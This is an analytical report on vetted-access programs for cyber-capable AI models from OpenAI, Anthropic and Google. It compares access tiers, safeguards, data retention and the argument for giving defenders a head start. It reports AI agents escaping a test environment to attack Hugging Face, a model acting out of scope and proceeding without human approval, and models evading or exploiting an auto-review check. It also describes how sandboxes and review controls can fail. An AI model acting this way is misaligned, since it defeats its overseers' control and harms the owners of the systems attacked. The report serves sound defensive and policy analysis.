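Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may decide that nothing around it is real and that an attack will hurt no one. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in them, so its 12% rate may overstate its rate on a real network. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of scope in real incidents. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much such beliefs affect Astra's behavior.

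Penetration testing makes such mistakes more likely. A test copy of the shop's server looks artificial because it has invented customers and no traffic. If someone has accidentally left it connected to the payment processor, the model could mistake the real payment system for part of the exercise.

### What customers have to do themselves

The shop needs limits that hold even if GPT-6 Cyber ignores its instructions. The most important is an isolated environment, where the test copy has no connection to the live server, the payment processor or the internet. The Hugging Face agents escaped from an environment with no direct internet access, so the shop also has to consider every service that the test machine can reach, such as a shared software repository. Isolating this model is especially hard because customers use it to find the kind of unknown flaw that could let it out.

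Narrow permissions reduce the harm if isolation fails. The agent has to read the upload page's code, run commands on the test copy and write a report, and it can do all of this without an employee's login or access to the company's other files. The shop should also remove real passwords from the test copy so the model cannot misuse them.

Codex also has a protection called auto-review. The user's settings define a sandbox in which the agent can work freely. When the agent tries to run certain commands outside the sandbox, a second model checks whether they are safe. It blocks any it classifies as unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

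OpenAI tested what its models do after such a refusal. Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured auto-review setup. Astra did neither. OpenAI built this test after training Astra, so Astra's training could not have included it.

Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so if the shop includes its whole office network, the agent can attack any machine there without triggering a review. The reviewing model can also make mistakes, particularly if nobody has given it a list of the systems the contract covers. Because auto-review is part of Codex, a team that calls the Responses API from its own software has to build an equivalent check.

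The shop's own software should enforce the pauses for human approval that OpenAI advises, because telling the model to ask isn't enough. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew no person had replied.

Human approval is also hard to sustain in a large search. If hundreds of agents each request approval several times an hour, the staff will start approving requests without reading them. The shop could avoid this by allowing routine commands on the test copy and requiring approval only when an agent tries to connect to a new system or use a credential.

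OpenAI requires some of these controls and only advises others.

| Control | Status for GPT-6 Cyber customers |
|---|---|
| Testing only systems the customer owns, operates or has permission to test | Required |
| Single sign-on | Required |
| API requests only from approved network addresses | Required by default |
| Independent network restrictions around the agent | Advised |
| Blocking actions outside the agent's permissions | Advised |
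| Human approval for ambiguous or high-risk actions | Advised |
| Audit logs | Advised |
| Auto-review in Codex | Unclear |

Most of the technical requirements control who can use the model, while the measures that limit which systems it can reach are mainly advice. OpenAI has not made clear whether its check of a customer's security setup covers isolation or human approval. Johnson reports that OpenAI has added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone requests high-risk actions. These could catch some mistakes, but OpenAI may not know that a customer's payment processor, for example, is off limits.

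## How OpenAI's earlier cyber programs worked

OpenAI began vetting customers for security work on February 5, 2026, nine months before it released GPT-6 Cyber. At first, approval only loosened the safeguards on a general coding model. OpenAI added specialized cyber models in April and the Blue and Red tiers in August. It changed who could apply at almost every step.

### February: identity checks for a coding model

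Trusted Access for Cyber started with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but as a precaution it added more cyber safeguards than ever before.

The safeguards included automated monitors for suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that they might disrupt honest security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. OpenAI decided to learn more about the people making such requests.

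Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers. Security researchers who wanted a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only program. OpenAI still barred approved users from stealing data, creating malware, or running destructive or unauthorized tests. It also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

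OpenAI expected other developers to release many models with similar abilities soon, including open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. OpenAI's vetting cannot stop an attacker who uses one of those models, so the company wanted defenders to have its best models first, even at some risk of misuse.

In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model to get OpenAI's safeguards for High cyber capability, according to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). People who had never used the coding model could now run into the same restrictions.

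### April: a model trained to refuse less

OpenAI released its first specialized cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on April 14. The company trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer legitimate security requests and to analyze compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. If the online shop's upload page used an image-processing program whose vendor keeps the source code secret, GPT-5.4-Cyber could still help the testers look for flaws in it.

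In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, and only customers in the highest ones could get GPT-5.4-Cyber. Existing members could ask to move up if they gave OpenAI more evidence that they were defenders. The first users were vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

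The basic identity check required a photo of a government ID, which Persona processed, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026), a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's. Willison also found OpenAI's announcement hard to follow. US government agencies could not use GPT-5.4-Cyber at launch, although OpenAI was discussing access with them, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*.

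OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to grant access based on clear, objective criteria and to automate more of the process over time. But it also wrote that models trained to be more permissive needed more restrictive releases. These two aims were hard to reconcile, and OpenAI gave priority to restriction with GPT-6 Cyber, choosing the first customers itself.

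The April announcement gave no separate Preparedness rating for GPT-5.4-Cyber, but OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.4 High.

### May: GPT-5.5-Cyber and Daybreak

On May 7, OpenAI gave a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. Most other approved defenders got GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model, with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the models' answers to two requests about the React flaw that OpenAI now uses in its setup guide. The first request was for a working exploit. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or offered only a defensive check. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to practice on.

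The second request was to use the exploit on a live website and run `uname`, which displays information about the operating system. The command is harmless, but an attacker who can run it can probably run harmful ones too. GPT-5.5 declined even with Trusted Access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and tried it on a local test server. The request included a web address but no evidence that the owner had agreed to a test, so OpenAI was relying on its vetting of the customer.

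OpenAI trained the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview mainly to refuse less. It did not intend the model to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, and it warned that the model might not beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

From June 1, OpenAI also required individuals who used its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a login.

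OpenAI launched Daybreak on May 11. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* includes the company's post from that day, and The Next Web published *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) on May 12. Some outlets date the launch to June, when OpenAI expanded the program. Daybreak combined the GPT-5.5 models with Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code. Trusted Access still controlled who could use the less restricted models.

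In June, a customer with Trusted Access might still need additional approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to OpenAI's help page at the time, *Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI already granted access only for internal security work and told applicants that a purchase did not guarantee access.

### June: a more skilled model and help with repairs

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22, still only to a limited group of trusted defenders. This version was both more capable and more permissive than GPT-5.5, according to the results in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

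| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

GPT-5.5-Cyber improved most over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, where it scored about 1.5 times as high. Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals, since a model that declines to write an exploit fails the task.

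The June ExploitGym scores are not comparable with later ones. By August, OpenAI had moved the test to a new, more secure environment, after its agents had used the old one to attack Hugging Face. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber when OpenAI compared the two that month, even though the 32.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber in November is lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June.

Also on June 22, OpenAI started the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which let security companies use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in their own products and services. Until then, approved organizations had mainly used the cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The program did not initially include the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber.

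OpenAI argued that AI had made flaws so easy to find that defenders could no longer fix them fast enough. This is a serious problem for open-source projects. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Large numbers of AI-generated reports, many of them wrong, could leave such small teams less time for repairs.

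OpenAI responded by founding Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. The program pays security researchers to check suspected flaws, remove duplicates and prepare patches before they contact a project's maintainers. More than 30 projects joined, including the Python programming language and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. In the first five days, the researchers found hundreds of issues to review, and the projects accepted dozens of patches.

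Volunteer maintainers benefit from this arrangement without having to apply for a restricted model, because the researchers do much of the work for them. Participating projects also receive ChatGPT Pro and API credits, and may get access to Codex Security.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering Trusted Access to more governments. By June 22, it had agreed to partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with European Union institutions.

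### August: Blue, Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI made its cyber filters stricter in July, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they could inconvenience honest users. On August 10, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, which removed these filters for approved defenders.

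Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue closed a gap that had affected Hugging Face (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Restrictions meant to stop attackers had kept the platform's staff from using the leading AI models while they responded to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Daybreak Red gave approved customers access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to individuals and organizations, with checks that included identity verification, account security and legal attestations. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High rather than Critical because its gains over Sol on some specialized tasks were not large enough for the higher rating.

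#### What the completion rate measures

OpenAI created an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to measure how often its models answer sensitive security requests. These include requests to chain several exploits, get past a login or gain higher privileges on a machine.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
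| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says the test measures whether a model will respond to a request, not whether the resulting attack works. A model could score 100% even if all its exploits failed.

In ExploitBench, another of OpenAI's tests, a model has to develop a flaw in Chrome's V8 component into a full exploit. Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard version, even though it completed only 2% of the sensitive requests.

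The 2% figure is also a poor measure of how useful Blue is for everyday work, because OpenAI chose requests that a cautious model would be likely to refuse rather than a typical mix of code reviews and malware analysis. A higher score is not always better for safety. A model that completes 95% of such requests would probably help a criminal about as readily as a penetration tester.

Coverage of GPT-6 Cyber's launch did not include a completion rate, so it is unclear whether the model refuses more or less than GPT-5.6-Cyber. The earlier model's rate was already high, which left little room for an increase. The rate could have fallen without making the model less useful if OpenAI's training to respect authorized scope led it to decline requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber should not have accepted.

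#### Where GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse

Infosecurity Magazine reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at every task, but OpenAI's own results include two exceptions.

One was ExploitBench, which normally limits a model to 300 turns, or steps. Sol scored highest and used fewer tokens to solve the tasks. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, which uses more tokens, so the 300-turn limit may have put it at a disadvantage.

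The other was a test of finding, demonstrating and reporting vulnerabilities in a software project. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because some of its reports were short and lacked detail. This matters outside the test too, because developers need a clear report to repair a flaw. The online shop's testers might have done best to use GPT-5.6-Cyber for the exploit and Sol for the report.

The specialized model did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on a test that asked models to exploit unknown flaws for the greatest possible impact and accurately report their severity.

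OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8. One caused V8 to skip a safety check when it converted a value to a whole number, so a missing value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 might not detect that it was past the end, and an attacker could read or change memory belonging to other parts of the program. The second flaw let the attack escape V8's internal sandbox. Google fixed the first flaw, which is rated high severity, after OpenAI reported it.

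In the same period, OpenAI used the model to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. It also found at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database.

#### The end of GPT-5.5-Cyber

GPT-5.6-Cyber replaced GPT-5.5-Cyber as OpenAI's best cyber model seven weeks after the full version of the older model came out. In August, OpenAI did not announce an end date for GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it now plans to remove the model from the API in February.

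Customers who built tools around GPT-5.5-Cyber will therefore have had little more than seven months with the full version. To move to a newer model, they have to change the model name in their code and check how the new model responds to the same instructions. GPT-5.6-Cyber is much more likely to carry out risky requests that GPT-5.5-Cyber would have refused, so customers who relied on those refusals would need other limits.

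### How the GPT-6 Cyber release compares

The table compares access to the model at each stage. For February, it describes the ordinary route to GPT-5.3-Codex rather than the invitation-only program.

| Release | Who could get access | Main checks | What approval allowed | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5 | Individuals and company teams | Identity | Security work with fewer interruptions | High |
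| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 14 | Vetted vendors, organizations and researchers | Identity and further evidence of defensive work | Fewer refusals and analysis of compiled software | High for GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 7 and June 22 | Critical infrastructure defenders, then other trusted defenders | Stronger verification and phishing-resistant sign-in | Exploit development and tests of live systems | Not stated, probably High |
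| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 10 | Approved individuals and organizations in Red | Identity, account security and legal attestations | Nearly all requests in OpenAI's completion test | High |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 5 | A small group of organizations in Red | Red vetting, model approval and a security check | More advanced exploit work within authorized scope | Critical |

The basic terms have not changed since February. Customers apply, let OpenAI check their identity and promise to do only authorized work, and in return they get fewer refusals. OpenAI has also released each specialized model to a limited group first.

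Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber partly continued OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI warned in its June rules that approval for Trusted Access did not automatically include GPT-5.5-Cyber. It also did not start opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red organization until November 5, so being in the top tier had not guaranteed access to the best cyber model before then. In November, OpenAI began explicitly requiring customers who had already passed its strictest general review to get separate approval.

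The IP allowlist was a clearer change, because earlier checks focused on the customer's identity and account security rather than the networks its requests came from.

In April, OpenAI warned that zero data retention (ZDR) might not be available with permissive models, because it could not see how customers used them. It was especially concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it might know even less about the user. Private Safety Processing now lets GPT-6 Cyber customers keep ZDR while OpenAI checks for patterns of misuse.

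GPT-6 Cyber was also the first model that OpenAI both rated Critical and trained to refuse fewer security requests.

In June, OpenAI let approved customers run GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in Codex, in internal security tools and in the automated systems that build and test their software. GPT-5.6-Cyber is available in Codex, through OpenAI's API and on Amazon Bedrock. As of November 30, GPT-6 Cyber was not available on Bedrock, so customers could use it in fewer places than its predecessor.

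### Who gained access and who lost it

OpenAI has stopped taking new applications from individual researchers for its highest level of access. They could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber in April and apply for Red in August, but by November they could apply only for Blue. OpenAI has not explained the change.

Most individuals with Blue access are also further behind the best available models than they were in the summer. In August, a researcher with Blue access could use Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, without its cyber filters. By the end of November, most individuals with Blue still faced standard safeguards on Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They did get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, which may be better at security work than the August flagship, so they may still be able to do as much as before.

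For ordinary security teams, access has mostly widened. OpenAI expanded from a pilot in February to hundreds of teams in April, then created a tier for everyday defense. In September, it added its $1 billion support program and later offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Teams without Red approval still have the same problem with the newest flagships as individuals do.

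Specialist security firms have gained the most. In February, they needed an invitation to get anything more permissive than GPT-5.3-Codex with looser safeguards. In June, partners could build GPT-5.5 into their services, and in August OpenAI added its specialized models to the program. Since November, every firm with Red approval has been eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Most still have to wait for GPT-6 Cyber, but a one-month wait is not yet unusual, because OpenAI took almost three months to start opening the previous model to all Red customers.

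## Anthropic, Google and the case for vetted access

Anthropic and Google also reserve their least restricted cyber models for vetted customers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber extra training that the public GPT-6 Astra did not get. Anthropic and Google each offer one model in two versions, with strong cyber safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved defenders.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic restricted its first model of this kind on April 7, 2026, a week before OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available.

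In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people.

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered a single level of access to the company's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three tiers.

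| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
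| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, and the tier determines how much the safeguards allow. A volunteer maintainer can apply to use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a reported flaw is real. At OpenAI, the same person could get only Daybreak Blue, which includes no specialized cyber model. Anthropic does not let individuals apply for access for exploit development either.

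Anthropic also publishes more specific criteria than OpenAI. To get Red Team Access, the online shop's testers would have to name their team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They would also need proof of a serious security program, such as a paid bug bounty that has run for a year, and evidence of their own skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. Meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee approval, but they let a firm judge beforehand whether it has a chance.

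Anthropic requires customers in the upper two tiers to turn off API keys in its developer console, so they cannot leak one. OpenAI's setup for GPT-6 Cyber still uses a project key and relies on the IP allowlist to make a stolen key useless.

Some applicants may fail for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that a government could compel an organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every new Specialized Access application with the US government. For current models, Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review.

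According to notices on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic then restored access for a set of US organizations with the government's approval.

Anthropic has given no date for a general release of Mythos. The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 60% less than GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so they do not show which model is better.

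### Google's 13-day head start

Google restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in July. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had not published its selection criteria or a date for general release.

On September 2, Google launched the Fairwind Program, which offered a newer cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, together with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. The program had more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software millions of others depend on.

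The rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* resemble those of Daybreak Red. Google checks an applicant's security history and ethical record, and requires sign-in methods that resist phishing. Only a partner's internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams may use the cyber model, and the partner may not share or resell access. Permitted work includes authorized attack simulations, malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google offers no route for individuals.

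Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 and gave it to Fairwind defenders first, in a version without cyber guardrails. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google considered a phased release necessary for safety and was still adjusting the guardrails for everyone else.

Everyone else waited only 13 days. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google was also adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Defenders outside the program now have a model with the same underlying skill, but it may refuse some of their work.

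### Who keeps the data

Both Anthropic and OpenAI want to look for misuse by comparing a customer's requests over time. At first they took different approaches to customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

From June 9, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that espionage and extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires its retention.

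The rule was a problem for businesses that aren't allowed to let outsiders see certain records, such as legal advice or drug-safety reports. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and in September announced a less strict arrangement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy, Private Safety Processing (PSP), the month before.

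OpenAI already requires PSP for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use ZDR. Anthropic's equivalent was due in the fall, but its Mythos 5.2 page still describes it as forthcoming. Until it arrives, some customers with an exemption can use Mythos 5.2 with ZDR. For them, Anthropic seems to have given up the long-term comparison that it cited as the reason for its rule.

Customers without ZDR will notice little difference, because both companies normally keep their data for about 30 days.

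Google takes another approach with "Cyber Permissive", its version of Argon. Under Google Cloud's terms, staff may review prompts flagged by an automated system, but customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default. Such agreements are probably most common among large customers, so Google's staff may review the heaviest users' prompts least often.

| | GPT-6 Cyber | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |
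|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Organizations with Red and model approval | Organizations, and individuals for Defense Access | Governments, Google Cloud customers and security partners |
| What approval unlocks | Exploit development and penetration testing | Depends on the tier | Attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis |
| Data | Normally up to 30 days, or ZDR with PSP | 30 days, or ZDR for exempt customers | Staff may review flagged prompts, with exemptions |
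| Wider release | Promised to all Red customers, no firm date | No date, but Fable 5.2 is public | Version with guardrails public since October 13 |

### Why defenders might go first

All three companies justify vetted access by arguing that the people who maintain software should get a model before attackers do. The model can find the same flaws for either group, so early access lets maintainers repair them before anyone exploits them. Flynn calls this period of early access an "adaptation window".

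The argument holds only if patches reach users before attackers catch up, attackers lack equally good tools in the meantime, and vetting keeps them away from the restricted models.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw in the online shop's server software on the third day of early access. The developer takes a week to write and test a fix, and the shop installs it two weeks later, on day 24, after Google's 13-day head start has ended. Attackers did not automatically catch up on October 13, though, because the public version of Argon has cyber safeguards. If those safeguards work, the defenders' advantage lasts longer.

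### Whether patches arrive in time

Three security organizations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, share OpenAI's view that defenders cannot repair flaws fast enough. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, they concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

CyberScoop reported that users of Anthropic's Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, so at least part of the benefit to defenders does not depend on restricted access.

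The first Glasswing findings included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Developers had fixed both by the time of the April announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it had found, and held back the details until a fix was in place.

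Argon likewise found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, and Zorz noted that Google did not say whether it had been patched. Google has also used AI agents to rewrite more than 800,000 lines of an operating system's core in a safer programming language, but that code was still being tested and reviewed at the start of October. Although this is a rewrite rather than a patch, it suggests that checking AI-written code can take much longer than producing it, even at a company with Google's resources.

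A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A short head start therefore helps most with software that updates itself, such as a browser. It helps less at hospitals and factories that cannot easily restart their machines, and these are among the organizations Google and Anthropic most want to protect.

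### How long attackers lack equal tools

The companies do not expect their lead to last. Anthropic wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, and in June that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner".

Recent progress supports them. OpenAI's models nearly tripled their capture-the-flag scores in three months of 2025. Anthropic's restricted models have also lost their lead quickly. Without its safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given only to a small set of vetted organizations. Opus 5.5 also did better on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third of what Mythos Preview did in April.

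A criminal who uses a public model has to get past its safeguards. Open-weight models are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards and no company can cut off their access. Flynn wrote that smaller open-weight models might struggle to repair complex vulnerabilities, although Google was promoting a competing product at the time. Attackers also care more about finding and exploiting flaws than about repairing them.

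The value of vetted access depends heavily on how far behind these models are. If they were six months behind, anyone could have downloaded a model comparable to Mythos Preview by October, and defenders would have had half a year to prepare. If they were three months behind, a comparable model would have been available in July, just after Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June. The lag may also differ between tasks, so a model could match Mythos Preview at finding simple flaws long before it could carry out a whole attack.

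A government with enough money and expertise could train its own model, so vetting is more likely to delay ordinary criminals than the best-funded attackers.

### Whether vetting keeps attackers out

Criminals can get around vetting by stealing an approved customer's account. Anthropic reported in September that some of the attempted misuse it had seen in previous months involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. It was describing misuse of AI models in general, not of Mythos specifically, but any program that limits access to approved customers has the same weakness.

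The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose 200 organizations have Specialized Access and each fills all 25 seats, for a total of 5,000 people. If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the account or losing control of it, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 39%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the example shows why a program that checks everyone carefully can still expect an occasional failure.

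One failure would not make the program useless, because the company can close a stolen account but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. How much harm a thief does before losing access depends on monitoring, so the exemptions from data retention matter. A thief who has already built an exploit can keep using it afterward.

The safeguards on accounts work against the first premise because every additional check also slows down honest defenders. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. If the head start lasts only a few months, a team that waits several weeks for approval loses much of it.

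### Who should choose the defenders

OpenAI itself stated one of the main objections to vetted access in April, when it wrote that it was not appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) made a similar point in its headline. It reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By then, more than 200 companies and governments had access.

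According to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an AI-written Machine Herald report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as "fear-based marketing." If the report is right, OpenAI adopted much the same policy for GPT-5.5-Cyber a month later.

Anthropic has partly conceded the objection. It wrote in April that an independent body of companies and governments might be best suited to host large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing in the long term. The October criteria also leave less room for lobbying than a list of hand-picked partners. But Anthropic still interprets the criteria, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

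Giving governments a larger role would not settle the matter. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access, so a power company outside the US that wants to test its grid may depend on US officials. An independent body could be fairer, but it would need sensitive information about the models and the applicants, and would have to work fast enough for the head start to be useful.

### Whether restriction favors large firms

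Large companies did get access first. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing and also belong to OpenAI's partner program. They sell security products, so early access may help them win customers from smaller competitors as well as protect the customers they have. TechRepublic wrote that most organizations would not be allowed to use Google's July model.

The companies reply that a small shop benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if the shop never gets access to a restricted model. But Microsoft will not check the shop's own code, such as its photo upload page.

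Anthropic and Google also offer smaller defenders funding and a less direct form of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work and access to Mythos 5 for Claude Enterprise customers through Claude Security scans. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with public models. Google has also funded 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, public school districts and local utilities.

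Anthropic's Defense Access goes further than any of these, because it lets an individual on an ordinary paid plan apply for the company's best cyber model. This weakens the claim that safety requires limiting such models to organizations, since Anthropic apparently considers it safe enough to give them to verified individuals if safeguards still block the most dangerous work. OpenAI could similarly offer Blue users a more restricted version of GPT-6 Cyber, though it might first have to train the model to refuse more.

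### The case for releasing nothing

A stricter position is that developers should keep such models to themselves. They could search important software on their own and report the flaws. OpenAI did much of this when it looked for flaws in Firefox and Linux. Outsiders would have no accounts to misuse, and the developer could hold back new findings whenever maintainers fell behind.

Anthropic came close to this position on general release. On June 2, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-class models widely. Only a week later, it relied on safeguards to release Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic had written that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but it initially gave up some precision. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company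 was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work.

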